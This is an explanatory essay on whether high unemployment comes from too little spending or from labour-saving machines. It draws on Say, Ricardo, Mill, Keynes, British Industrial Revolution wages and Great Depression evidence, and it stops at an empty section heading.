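# Lack of Demand or Machines? Two Explanations of High Unemployment

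## What the two explanations say and how their predictions differ

People are unemployed when they are looking for paid work and do not have it. Every market economy always has some unemployment, and occasionally a country has a lot. Two explanations of high unemployment have competed since the early nineteenth century. One is that machines, and lately computer programs, have taken over work that people used to do, leaving too little for everyone. The other is that total spending has fallen, so firms cannot sell what a full workforce would produce, and they lay people off. Most macroeconomists prefer the spending explanation for sharp rises in unemployment, while many other people blame machines. The two explanations predict different patterns in output, productivity and job openings, so we can compare them using published statistics.

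### The basic terms

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed if they have no job, have actively searched for one within the past four weeks and could start now. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone who is working or looking for work. In November 2026 the US rate was 4.0%, or 6.9 million people, according to the official figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Jobless people who have stopped looking are not part of the labour force, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to U.S. Economy* explains, so the rate can fall when people give up looking as well as when they find work.

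A vacancy is a job that an employer is trying to fill. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's goods and services. Wants and needs count only when people spend money on them, so a family with a leaking roof and no money to fix it adds nothing to aggregate demand. Economists often track aggregate demand through nominal GDP, the money value of everything an economy produces in a period, unadjusted for inflation.

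Economists usually divide unemployment into three kinds. Frictional unemployment arises because workers and employers take time to find each other even when there are enough suitable jobs. OpenStax's *21.4 What Causes Changes in Unemployment over the Long Run*, a chapter of an economics textbook, puts it at perhaps one to two percentage points of the unemployment rate. Structural unemployment persists because the unemployed do not match the available jobs in skill, location or industry. The textbook's example is the aerospace engineers who lost their jobs when the US space programme shrank in the 1970s. No machine replaced those engineers, so technology is only one possible cause of structural unemployment. Demand-deficient unemployment, which textbooks usually call cyclical, exists because total spending is too low to employ everyone willing to work at current wages. The "natural rate" of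 unemployment is the frictional and structural unemployment that remains when the economy is neither booming nor in recession.

The machine explanation has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, new technology makes some people's skills obsolete while employers elsewhere look for workers with other skills. In the stronger form, technology reduces the total amount of labour that employers want, so there are too few jobs of any sort and retraining does not help.

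### Losing a job and a rise in joblessness

Displacement is the loss of a particular job because a machine or program now does the work. It happens constantly, but it is by itself a poor guide to the national unemployment rate, which depends on the balance between jobs lost and jobs found. US employers hired 5.4 million people in October 2026, while 5.2 million quit, retired or lost their jobs, according to the official count in Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). The following month, employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A net loss that small can include millions of individual job losses, some of them to machines.

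In the mid-2000s, the jobs of about 7% of American workers disappeared in any three-month period, according to OpenStax. The unemployment rate still hardly moved during 2005, because roughly as many people found work as lost it. To explain a rise in the rate, one must show that workers were losing jobs faster or finding new ones more slowly.

Economists have often blurred this distinction. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment?*, searched twelve leading economics journals for "technological unemployment" and found 133 articles that used the phrase in a relevant way. Of these, 85 gave no definition, 67 did not indicate whether they meant individuals, occupations or the whole economy, and 95 did not indicate how long the unemployment was supposed to last. The same finding can therefore count for or against technological unemployment. Suppose a new loom puts weavers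 out of work and most of them find other jobs within a year. An economist who applies the phrase to any occupation that loses work will report technological unemployment, while one who means a lasting rise in the national unemployment rate will report that the weavers' case refutes it.

This is a reason to be wary of the apparent agreement in the literature. In Küsters and Schneider's sample, 97 articles stated or implied that technological unemployment was possible and only four denied it. The two historians suspect that this consensus may rest on a misunderstanding. Only 36 articles held that technological unemployment had actually occurred. Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist known for the idea of "creative destruction", stretched the term furthest. In 1939 he argued that cyclical unemployment is technological unemployment, because innovation drives the business cycle. Under that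 definition, the two explanations are no longer rivals.

Küsters and Schneider propose specifying the scale of technological unemployment. They use "aggregate technological unemployment" to mean a rise in the overall unemployment rate that results from technological advance. Only this aggregate kind is an alternative to a shortage of spending as an explanation of a national unemployment rate. "Displacement" is the clearer word for what happened to the weavers.

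### Hot dogs and buns

In *The Accidental Theorist* (1997), a column for the online magazine Slate, the American economist Paul Krugman uses a small invented economy to show why displacing workers need not raise unemployment, and also what can go wrong. *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, has a version with smaller numbers.

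The economy makes only hot dogs and buns, buyers always want one of each, and labour is the only input. A hot dog takes 2 units of labour and a bun takes 1, so 30 units make 10 pairs, with 20 units working on hot dogs and 10 on buns. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, a pair takes 2 units instead of 3, and the same 30 units make 15 pairs, with 15 units working on each good. Five units of labour have moved from hot dogs to buns, nobody is out of work, and output has risen by half.

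Someone who visited only the hot-dog factories would find output up by half and a quarter of the jobs gone. Krugman imagines a famous journalist who does this on a larger scale and concludes that the whole economy is running out of work. His target was William Greider, whose book *One World, Ready or Not* had just appeared. The journalist commits a fallacy of composition, because what is true of one industry need not be true of all industries together. Krugman also pointed to American experience since 1970. Manufacturing output had roughly doubled while manufacturing employment fell slightly. Service output had also roughly doubled, but productivity rose little and service employment grew by 90%.

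The good outcome assumes that hot-dog makers can become bakers and that buyers will take 15 pairs instead of 10. Krugman defends the second assumption mainly by arguing that whatever firms sell becomes somebody's income, so income rises with output and there is no evident reason for consumption to lag. This is a good reason to expect spending to keep up over time, but it does not guarantee that spending will keep up in any given year. Krugman grants that recessions happen, but he attributes them to people trying to hold more cash than exists, not to having too many machines. In principle, falling prices and wages could restore sales, but money wages in particular fall slowly or not at all.

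The table below shows the results of dropping the assumptions one at a time. In the last row, there is no machine, and buyers cut back from 10 pairs to 8.

| Case | Pairs made | Labour employed | Labour idle | Pairs per unit of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Machine; workers move and buyers take 15 pairs | 15 | 30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Machine; buyers want 15 pairs but workers cannot move | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
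| Machine; workers can move but buyers take only 10 pairs | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| No machine; buyers take only 8 pairs | 8 | 24 | 6 | 0.33 |

If workers cannot move between trades, the bakeries have 5 units' worth of vacancies that the idle hot-dog makers cannot fill, which is structural unemployment. If buyers still buy only 10 pairs, just as many hot-dog makers are idle, but there are no vacancies, and extra spending would put all of them to work. If there is no machine and spending falls, output also falls, productivity stays the same, and both trades lose a fifth of their jobs.

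The lump-of-labour fallacy is the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so that any work a machine does is work lost to people. In the hot-dog economy, this means assuming that nobody will ever want an eleventh pair. The assumption fits poorly with history. Yudkowsky notes that the share of the population in farming fell from 95% to 2% over about four centuries in developed countries, without leaving the other 93% unemployed. Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the dominant textbook of the postwar decades, warned against the fallacy from its second edition on. As Küsters and Schneider recount, Samuelson thought that people might pick up the belief from living through technological unemployment or a depression. That seems right, because weak spending in a slump does limit the amount of paid work for a time, and someone who shares out the remaining hours is responding to a real shortage.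 The error is to think the limit is permanent. Machines might still cause mass joblessness, but one cannot infer this just from the fact that they do more of the work.

### Five tests

The differences between these cases suggest five questions to ask about any period of high unemployment. A US congressional study ran the first formal tests of this kind in 1961.

| Test | If spending is too low | If machines are the cause | One way it can mislead |
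|---|---|---|---|
| Did output fall? | Yes, along with employment | No, output holds up or grows while jobs disappear | An epidemic can close workplaces and cut output for reasons of its own |
| Did productivity jump? | No jump is necessary | Yes, output per hour speeds up as joblessness rises | Average productivity rises if firms dismiss their least productive workers first |
| Was joblessness concentrated? | No, most industries and regions lose jobs | Yes, in the jobs that new machines can do | Slumps hit construction and heavy industry hardest, with or without new machines |
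| Were there vacancies? | Few, because firms stop hiring | Many, in work that the unemployed cannot do or reach | A long slump can itself leave more unemployment beside the same number of vacancies |
| Did more spending bring jobs back? | Yes | Only a little | New spending can employ people whom machines displaced |

None of the five is decisive alone. For example, the machine explanation requires a jump in productivity, but such jumps also occur in good times. According to OpenStax, growth in US output per hour rose from 1.7% a year in 1980–1995 to 2.6% in 1995–2001. Unemployment stayed below 4.5% from 1998 until after the 2001 recession had begun. The textbook attributes the low unemployment to wages being slow to catch up with productivity, which made hiring unusually profitable for a while.

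Researchers have studied the vacancy test in the most detail. It rests on the Beveridge curve, the relation between vacancies and unemployment, which normally move in opposite directions. In a recession, firms create fewer vacancies, and job seekers then take longer to find work. Elsby, Michaels and Ratner (2014) survey the research and identify these swings in vacancy creation as a central cause of movements along the curve. When the curve itself shifts outward, unemployment is higher than before at the same level of vacancies. Economists have traditionally taken such a shift to mean that the unemployed no longer fit the jobs on offer, as the weaker form of the machine explanation predicts.

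Slumps can also shift the curve. Anderson and Lubik (2026), in *The Natural Beveridge Curve*, find that the shifts tend to be larger after longer and deeper recessions (or expansions), and they warn that the raw curve is likely to combine cyclical and structural change. To separate the two, they estimate long-run levels of unemployment and vacancies from US data going back to 1959, and treat the distance between these and the actual figures as the part that policy might influence. Peter Diamond and Ayşegül Şahin took the record back to 1951. According to the World Economic Forum's *What does the Beveridge Curve tell us about the US jobs market?* (2015), they found several outward shifts, none of which indicated a major structural change or a rise in structural unemployment. An outward shift is therefore weak evidence for the machine explanation. Plentiful vacancies count against the stronger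 form of that explanation, but a lack of vacancies does not count for it, because vacancies would also fall in an ordinary slump, so that case has to be decided on output and productivity.

The spending test follows from the definition of structural unemployment. CEPR's *The Beveridge Curve and Structural Unemployment*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, points out that more demand will not do much for the unemployed if they lack the skills for the available jobs or live in the wrong place. A strong recovery in jobs after a rise in spending is therefore good evidence that the unemployed were employable all along, but weaker evidence about what put them out of work. The hot-dog makers who lost their jobs to a machine while buyers stuck at 10 pairs would easily find work after such a rise, even though the machine had displaced them. Yudkowsky likewise argues that a policy can cure unemployment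 without reversing its original cause.

### Spikes, trends and mixed causes

The speed at which unemployment rises also helps distinguish the two explanations. In Yudkowsky's account, automation is a weak force in any single year but pushes the same way for decades, whereas financial shocks are stronger within a year and may reverse later. Some arithmetic supports this. At the 2.6% productivity growth of 1995–2001, which was fast by recent standards, producing the same output would take about 2.5% fewer hours each year. Even if output didn't grow and no displaced worker found other work, unemployment would rise by roughly two and a half percentage points a year. A five-point jump in one year would need either an extraordinary burst of automation, which ought to be visible in the productivity figures, or a sudden failure of displaced workers to find new jobs. In the second case, that failure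 is what needs explaining, since machines had been displacing people all along.

A shortage of spending can last for years, but it does not easily explain unemployment that rises slowly over decades, through booms as well as recessions, or stays high even while an economy grows at a solid pace. Structural causes fit better, though they need not be machines. Many European countries have had unemployment near 10% or higher through good years and bad since the 1970s, and OpenStax blames generous benefits and rules that make hiring and firing costly.

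Both causes can also operate at once. Sumner Slichter, the American economist who probably coined the term "technological unemployment", wrote in February 1928 that unemployment at the time had both a cyclical and a technological cause, and he thought the technological one more important. Such causes can be hard to separate. Suppose the hot-dog machine arrives and buyers raise their purchases only from 10 pairs to 12. Output and productivity have risen, but the 12 pairs take only 24 units of labour, leaving 6 idle. Without the machine, 12 pairs would have needed 36 units, more than the economy has, so the machine seems to be the cause. But there would also have been no unemployment if buyers had taken 15 pairs, so the shortfall in spending seems just as much to be the cause.

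## Machines and gluts in economic debate before 1929

By the 1820s, economists in Britain and France were arguing about both explanations, but mostly as separate questions. They debated whether machinery harmed workers, and whether an economy could produce more of everything than people would buy, which they called a general glut. The English economist David Ricardo, for example, came to believe that machines could leave workers without jobs, but still denied that a general glut was possible.

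### Say on how displaced workers find new jobs

The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, in *A Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in 1803, accepted that a new machine puts some people out of work. When a city replaces its water-carriers with pipes, he wrote, the inhabitants have as much water as before, but the carriers' income goes to mechanics and to whoever financed the works. He gave several reasons to expect the harm to pass. Machines take a long time to build and longer to spread, so workers can prepare and the government can step in. A footnote, which Küsters and Schneider quote, suggests public works such as canals and roads. Building the machines also employs people, in the case of the pipes masons, smiths and carpenters. Finally, the product gets cheaper, which helps everyone who buys it, including the workers who used to make it.

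A cheaper product can create jobs in the same industry if people buy enough more of it. Say estimated that one printer did the work of 200 copyists, so printing must have put 199 of every 200 copyists out of work. Yet he guessed that books employed a hundred times as many people in his own day as before printing, counting type-founders, paper-makers and booksellers. If people do not want more of the product, the displaced workers can make something else. Two people with a water mill could grind as much wheat as twenty had pounded by hand, and the other eighteen could make new goods to exchange for flour.

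These arguments are known as compensation theory, because new jobs are supposed to make up for the lost ones. Some are stronger than others. Machine-building can replace only some of the lost work, since a machine that took as much labour to build and run as it saved would hardly be worth buying. Growth in the same industry depends on how much more people buy when the price falls, and books and cotton were unusually favourable cases. The eighteen former grinders need someone to buy whatever they make next. Karl Marx later objected that displaced workers had skills suited to one trade and entered a labour market that was already full. Say called the harm transient but did not specify how long it would last. His best evidence was that most of the Normandy spinners who smashed spinning-jennies in 1789 eventually found jobs in the new mills.

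### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo at first took much the same view as Say, and in 1819 he said publicly that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He reasoned that if a machine quadrupled the output of stockings while demand only doubled, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs, but the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owner would use it to hire people to make something else. He withdrew this argument as far as workers were concerned in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the 1821 edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. The capital might still exist, he now argued, but in the form of a machine, which could not be used to pay wages.

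His example is a capitalist with £20,000 who farms and manufactures necessities. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 is in a stock of food and necessities that supports the workers for a year. In an ordinary year the workers produce £15,000 worth of goods. The capitalist consumes £2,000, a profit of 10%, and has £13,000 left to start again. Then, for one year, the capitalist has half the workers build a machine.

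| | Ordinary year | Year the machine is built | Later years, with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of machine produced | – | £7,500 | – |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left to pay next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

Nobody loses a job during the year the machine is built. At the end of that year, the owner still has £20,000 of capital, but £14,500 of it is now in buildings, tools and the machine. Only £5,500 is left for wages, a fall of 58%. The owner's profit is the same as before, so Ricardo asked why a capitalist should care whether total output is worth £3,000 or £15,000. But workers' employment depends on that total, and Ricardo concluded that their belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

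These workers are unemployed because their employer has less to pay them with, not because goods lack buyers. The example also shows that the first of the five tests can mislead, since output halves, which would normally suggest a fall in spending. Productivity points to the right cause, because output per pound of wages rises 18%, from about £1.15 to £1.36. Ricardo also described a case in which output need not fall. A farmer with a hundred men finds that he would produce more if the food for fifty of them went to horses instead. The farm's output may well rise, but the fifty men are still out of work unless the extra income is enough to employ them too.

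Ricardo thought that his example exaggerated how much unemployment machines would cause in practice, because it supposed that a machine was suddenly discovered and widely used. He wrote that inventions came gradually and mostly affected how people invested new savings, rather than drawing on the funds that already paid wages. Cheaper goods would also help owners to save more, and these savings would soon employ as many people as before. He opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ no one in Britain.

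The example also assumes that a stock of goods saved in advance, which economists called the wages fund, limits what employers can pay. Employers who can borrow are less constrained. DeLong (2023), in *The Hinge of Human History*, notes that John Stuart Mill, the leading British economist of the next generation, had decided by the last edition of his own *Principles*, in 1871, that a fixed fund was not a useful way to think about wages. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, identify two sets of assumptions under which Ricardo's logic holds. But Ricardo showed only that machines could cause a spell of unemployment, whose length would depend on how quickly owners saved and hired again.

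Historians disagree about what changed David Ricardo's mind about machinery. In April 1821, he privately credited John Barton, who had published a pamphlet on the condition of the labouring classes in 1817. Some scholars see the influence of his friend Thomas Malthus. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think the likely cause was automation's effect on textile workers.

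### Gluts and the demand for money

The argument about gluts began from another chapter of Say's *Treatise*, in which he argues that "it is production which opens a demand for products". Say answered merchants who blamed poor sales on a lack of money by arguing that customers can get money only by selling something of their own, and that merchants want it only to buy something else. Money therefore serves only to exchange some goods for others. If cloth does not sell, people have made too much cloth or too little of what could be exchanged for it. When English manufactures piled up unsold in Brazil, Say blamed Brazil for producing too little to exchange for them. The view that there can be too much of one product but never of all products at once became known as Say's law.

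Malthus, the Swiss economist J.-C.-L. Simonde de Sismondi and the Scottish clergyman Thomas Chalmers all disagreed. Malthus argued that if landlords and capitalists saved too much, adding to production while buying too little for their own use, the demand for labour would stagnate. Keynes later reprinted the passage in *The general theory of employment, interest and money*. Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* also described people "thrown out of work by the sudden falling off of demand", for whom neither charity nor higher poor rates had provided enough jobs. Sismondi came closest to joining the two debates, because he thought inventions that raised productive power could make a glut worse.

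Malthus's side lost the argument to opponents who replied that people save in order to invest, and that investment is also spending. *Right Back Where We Started From* (Grieve, 2013) quotes Keynes's later verdict that Malthus could point to shortages of demand but could not explain how they arose.

Mill sided with Say, but his *Of the Influence of Consumption on Production*, written in about 1830 and published in 1844, gives a good explanation of general gluts. It begins with barter, where nobody can sell without buying in the same act. Money separates the two, so a person can sell now and buy a year later. Sometimes nearly everyone wants to sell quickly and put off buying. Goods of every kind then go unsold, because people "liked better to possess money than any other commodity". Mill saw no harm in calling this a general excess, since there is too much of everything relative to money.

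This concession is important because it means that sales can fall across the whole economy even if people still want more goods and nobody has installed a new machine. Mill also linked sales to jobs. He wrote that a shop's unsold stock is idle capital, which the owner can turn into wages and tools when a new customer buys it. He imagined two shopkeepers who lacked only customers and agreed to buy from each other. Each puts more capital to work and can afford to buy more, so the country gains as well.

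The concession also exposes a gap in compensation theory. When the water mill makes flour cheaper, households have money left over, but the eighteen former grinders get new jobs only if someone spends it. If everyone tries to build up cash instead, the grinders stay unemployed, like the hot-dog makers whose customers would not buy an eleventh pair.

Mill insisted that a general excess of goods could only be temporary, since people who had sold without buying would eventually buy. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, he described a commercial crisis as "an under-supply of money" that followed a collapse of credit. He thought the remedy was to restore confidence, and that producing less would not help. He called the theory of general over-production absurd, but he and Malthus both accepted that most goods could go unsold at once. They disagreed about why this happened and whether it could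 last. Mill gave little reason to think such a glut must be brief, beyond the fact that people want money in order to spend it.

Later economists kept his conclusion. According to Grieve, the neoclassical school that emerged in the 1870s accepted that employment could fall for a while if banks were slow to adjust interest rates and money wages did not follow prices. Its members expected employment to return to normal on its own.

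### Wages in early industrial Britain

The usual evidence against Say's optimism is the record of British wages. An addendum to *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* quotes the American economist Tyler Cowen, who dated the start of mechanisation to the 1770s or 1780s and the big wage gains to the 1840s. He counted this as more than fifty years of labour-market trouble from automation. Econlib's *Why should it be different this time?* (2017) reproduces a later version of the argument, based on the economic historian Gregory Clark's estimates. In these, English real wages may have fallen by about 10% between 1770 and 1810, and sustained gains took 60 to 70 years to arrive. Cotton weavers fared especially badly. Acemoglu and Johnson report that the weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries.

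Brett, a commenter on Cowen's blog, replied that steam-powered machinery did not spread to most industries until the 1830s and 1840s, so for much of this period there was little automation to blame. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but according to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003), steam only drew level with water as a source of power in 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power. This is a good answer for the economy as a whole but a weaker one for textile workers, because inventors originally developed the main advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power.

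Wages may also have kept up with output better than Cowen's account implies. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, finds that real earnings rose by 11.6% between 1770 and 1820, while output per worker rose by 15.9%. Slow growth in output per worker was the main reason wages rose so little. Other estimates, for 1780 to 1840, put wage growth between 12% and 46.5%, compared with about 38% for output per worker. Crafts also estimates that labour's share of national income rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, although an earlier study by the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that it fell to 44.4%.

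Even the most pessimistic of these series would not be evidence of mass unemployment. A displaced weaver who takes a worse job lowers the average wage without changing the unemployment rate. In a slump, prices can fall faster than money wages, so real wages rise for people who keep their jobs while others lose theirs.

Population growth was also a strong reason for British wages to stagnate even if everyone had work. It sped up from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year over the next half-century. Crafts estimated that the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter under earlier conditions, so a small rise was a fairly good result. War added to the strain, as Cowen acknowledged. Ricardo's chapter on machinery describes how the end of a war can also push wages down, as taxpayers go back to buying wine and furniture with the money that had supported soldiers, and the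 former soldiers compete for jobs.

The productivity test also counts against machines as a cause of economy-wide unemployment in these years. Output per worker grew by just under 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, far too slowly to explain a sudden rise in unemployment.

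## The Great Depression: machines or a collapse of spending

The Great Depression produced the highest unemployment ever recorded in the United States. Factories had adopted new machinery quickly in the previous decade, so many people at the time blamed machines. Most economists now blame a collapse in spending, because output, prices and the money supply all fell along with employment.

### Unemployment, output, prices and money

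US unemployment rose from 3.2% in 1929 to about 25% in 1933. Figures for the following years depend on whether people on government work-relief projects count as unemployed, as they do in the traditional series. In 1976 the economist Michael Darby argued for counting them as employed, which lowers the 1937 rate from 14.3% to 9.2%.

| Year | Unemployment, relief workers counted as unemployed | Unemployment, relief workers counted as employed | Real output (1929 = 100) |
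|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 100 |
| 1933 | about 25% | about 21% | 70 |
| 1937 | 14.3% | 9.2% | 98 |
| 1938 | about 19% | about 12.5% | 93 |
| 1940 | 14.6% | nearly 10% | 109 |

The economist Christina Romer (1991) reports in *What Ended the Great Depression?* that real output fell 35% between 1929 and 1933 and then rose 33% by 1937. These are logarithmic changes, in which a fall and a rise of equal size cancel out. In ordinary percentages, output fell about 30% and had almost regained its 1929 level by 1937. Output was still roughly a quarter below the level it would have reached if the steady growth of the mid-1920s had continued.

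Consumer prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and because output also fell, nominal GDP dropped by nearly half. The money stock (cash and bank deposits) shrank by about a third as banks failed and worried customers withdrew their savings. It then recovered quickly. Romer finds that M1, a narrow measure of cash and deposits that people can spend at once, grew by nearly 10% a year from 1933 to 1937, compared with 2.9% a year in the mid-1920s. By 1940 the money stock was larger than in 1929, although prices were still almost a fifth lower.

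### The case against machines

In the 1920s, American factories installed small electric motors on each machine, replacing the overhead shafts and belts that had distributed power from a central engine. The economic historian Alexander Field (2026) explains in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* that this allowed firms to redesign the whole factory and brought huge gains in productivity. Manufacturers made far more in 1929 than in 1919 with about the same number of workers. Anyone who had watched this could reasonably suspect that the economy was running out of uses for labour, and Slichter had already blamed machines for much of the unemployment of 1928.

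The phrase "technological unemployment" came into frequent use in these years, according to Küsters and Schneider. Its best-known definition comes from John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", where he used it to mean unemployment that arises because ways of saving labour are "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He called this a temporary phase of maladjustment, and predicted that within a century people might need to work only fifteen hours a week. Keynes did not blame machines alone. In the same essay he complained that the world's banking system was keeping interest rates too high, and by 1936 he had built a theory of unemployment around a shortage of spending.

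The Technocracy movement went further. Its leader, Howard Scott, worked with engineers at Columbia University who were charting the growth of energy use and output per worker in American industry. Scott claimed that machines had made an economy of prices and wages obsolete, and that unemployment would keep rising until engineers took over production and distributed its output. Technocracy became a national craze in the winter of 1932–33. Columbia cut its ties with Scott in January 1933, after critics attacked his figures and credentials, and the craze soon faded.

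Better evidence of rapid technical progress came seventy years later. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, measured the growth of multifactor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) between years when the economy was near a peak. In the private economy outside farming, it grew by 2.31% a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.02% in the 1920s and 1.29% from 1941 to 1948. Progress was also unusually broad. Productivity growth more than doubled in electric utilities, and railways ran more efficiently with less capital. Manufacturers employed 10,918 research scientists and engineers in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940.

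Output was 33% to 40% higher in 1941 than in 1929, although about as many people were working, according to Econlib's (2011) review of Field's book. One would expect this if machines were doing a growing share of the work.

These figures call for some caution. Firms may have kept their best workers and dismissed the rest, though Field replies that this cannot explain much of a productivity rise between two years of fairly full employment. But unemployment in 1941 was still 9.9%, or 6% on Darby's count, so the two years are not perfectly comparable. The choice of end date also matters. An earlier calculation by John Kendrick, whose data Field used, stopped in 1937 and found multifactor productivity growing by only 1.6% a year, more slowly than in the 1920s. Field rejects 1937 as an end date because so many people were still out of work. His finding is therefore most reliable for the period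 as a whole, and is weaker evidence about the years when unemployment was rising.

### What fell between 1929 and 1933

Labour-saving machines do not by themselves explain why output fell, and they did not save enough labour to explain the lost jobs. On Field's figures, output per hour in the private economy grew by about 2.5% a year between 1929 and 1941. After four years at that rate, firms could make the same output with about 9% fewer hours. Firms making 30% less would have needed far fewer workers even with the same machines they had in 1929.

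Ricardo's example, in which building a machine uses up the funds that had paid wages, shows that machines can sometimes reduce output. This could have happened in the Depression only if owners had been investing heavily in machinery, but they were investing very little. Field finds that the private sector used hardly any more capital in 1941 than in 1929.

The timing of productivity growth does not fit the machine explanation either. Field cites a study of ten manufacturing industries in which Ben Bernanke and Martin Parkinson found that productivity rose and fell sharply with output during the 1930s, and tended to grow fastest while firms were hiring. *Believe it or not! The 1930s was a technologically progressive decade* measures technological change from the Library of Congress catalogue, and likewise finds that it slowed in the early 1930s and sped up remarkably after 1934. The slowdown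 does not seem to have contributed much to the Depression. The United States had no official count of vacancies at the time, but the pattern of job losses offers some evidence. Field notes that chemists and engineers, who worked where technology was changing fastest, generally kept their jobs, while construction workers did not.

### The telephone operators

Machines did put many people out of work between the wars, and telephone operators are the best-documented case. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women, and AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Over the next twenty years the company installed dial telephones and mechanical switches in more than half of its network, one city at a time.

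In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) use the differences in timing to measure the effects. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. They compared census records from more than 2,800 smaller cities, 261 of which switched by 1940. To follow individual women, many of whom changed their names when they married, they linked the census to family trees that people had compiled on a genealogy website.

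After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators there fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately. Women who had been operators did worse over the following decade than similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, after adjusting for how operators fared in cities that had not switched. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. Former operators of all ages who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less. A government survey of 78 displaced operators found that, a year later, the telephone company had rehired 18 of them and another 33 had found work in other industries, but many had been unemployed in between.

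Young women who reached working age after the switch fared much better. Their employment rate was essentially unchanged because more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. This estimate is not very precise, and a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs is near the limit of what the data can rule out. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no clear sign that wages fell, but could not rule out changes of up to 10% in either direction.

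This recovery depended on how much other local employers were hiring. In the cities where the Depression hit hardest, employment among young women did fall after the switch, and it fell more where the local slump was deeper. This supports the view that weak spending can turn displacement into lasting unemployment, although operators were too small a group to affect the national rate much. Their jobs made up about 2% of employment among young, white, American-born women.

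### Leaving the gold standard

The most persuasive evidence for the spending explanation comes from comparing countries. In the late 1920s most industrial countries were on the gold standard, under which governments promised to exchange currency for a fixed amount of gold. A central bank that created too much money risked losing its gold, so it had little freedom to fight a slump. Some countries, such as Britain, left the gold standard in 1931 and let their currencies lose value, while France stayed on it until 1936.

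Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, compared ten West European countries. They plotted each country's industrial production in 1935 against the gold value of its currency, with both set to 100 in 1929. The line that best fits the data is:

*industrial production = 153.9 − 0.69 × gold value of the currency*

A country that had kept its currency's old value in gold, like France, would be expected to have industrial production about 15% below its 1929 level. A country whose currency was worth 59% as much gold as before, like Britain, would be expected to have production about 13% above it. Differences in currency values accounted for a little over half of the variation in industrial production between countries.

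A fall in spending explains this pattern more easily than machines do. Machines would have had to do much more damage in countries that stayed on gold than in those that left, for no obvious reason. Devaluation made a country's exports cheaper and its imports more expensive, and it allowed the central bank to cut interest rates. Eichengreen and Sachs found that countries that devalued exported more and mostly had lower interest rates. They also had lower real wages, because prices rose relative to money wages, and this made hiring more profitable.

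Ten countries are a small sample, but Eichengreen and Sachs give three reasons to doubt that recovery caused devaluation rather than the other way round. Recovery began after devaluation in every case. Fast-growing countries were gaining gold, so growth could not have forced them off the gold standard. And countries' attitudes to devaluation depended largely on their experiences in the 1920s, when the French lived through a traumatic inflation and the British did not.

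A harder objection is that some of the gain came at other countries' expense, since a country that exports more may take sales from others. Eichengreen and Sachs accept that this happened, but argue that all the countries could have gained if they had devalued together and expanded their money supplies.

### Money and the American recovery

In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the depth of the American slump on the fall in the money stock, which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could have prevented by lending to failing banks and buying bonds. They looked for times when the money stock changed for reasons largely unrelated to current business conditions, and examined what followed. Peter Temin objected in 1976 that the money stock might have fallen because spending had already collapsed and people and firms therefore wanted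 to hold less money. The two sides disagreed about why people spent less, but neither thought that machines had caused the slump.

Romer applied a similar method to the recovery. She began with two recessions, in 1921 and 1938, that followed sharp tightening of both monetary and government budget policy. She assumed that policy accounted for all of each recession, and from this she estimated how strongly output responded to each kind of policy. Reducing money growth by one percentage point lowered output growth the following year by about 0.82 points. Raising the government's budget surplus by 1% of output lowered output growth by only 0.23 points.

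She then calculated what would have happened from 1933 onwards if money had grown at its normal rate. Output would have been about 25% lower in 1937 and nearly 50% lower in 1942 (again in logarithms). Budget deficits changed so little that they contributed almost nothing to the recovery before 1942. The economist E. Cary Brown had concluded in 1956 that fiscal policy failed in the 1930s "not because it did not work, but because it was not tried".

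Romer acknowledges that these rough estimates would be too high if anything besides policy had contributed to the two recessions. But even if money had only half the effect she estimated, output in 1942 would have been about 25% lower without the extra money growth. The recovery probably did not cause that growth. The money came mainly from gold, which flowed in after President Franklin Roosevelt devalued the dollar and later as Europeans moved their wealth away from the threat of war. Banks were also holding more reserves relative to their deposits, whereas a lending boom would normally have lowered that ratio.

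### The relapse and the war

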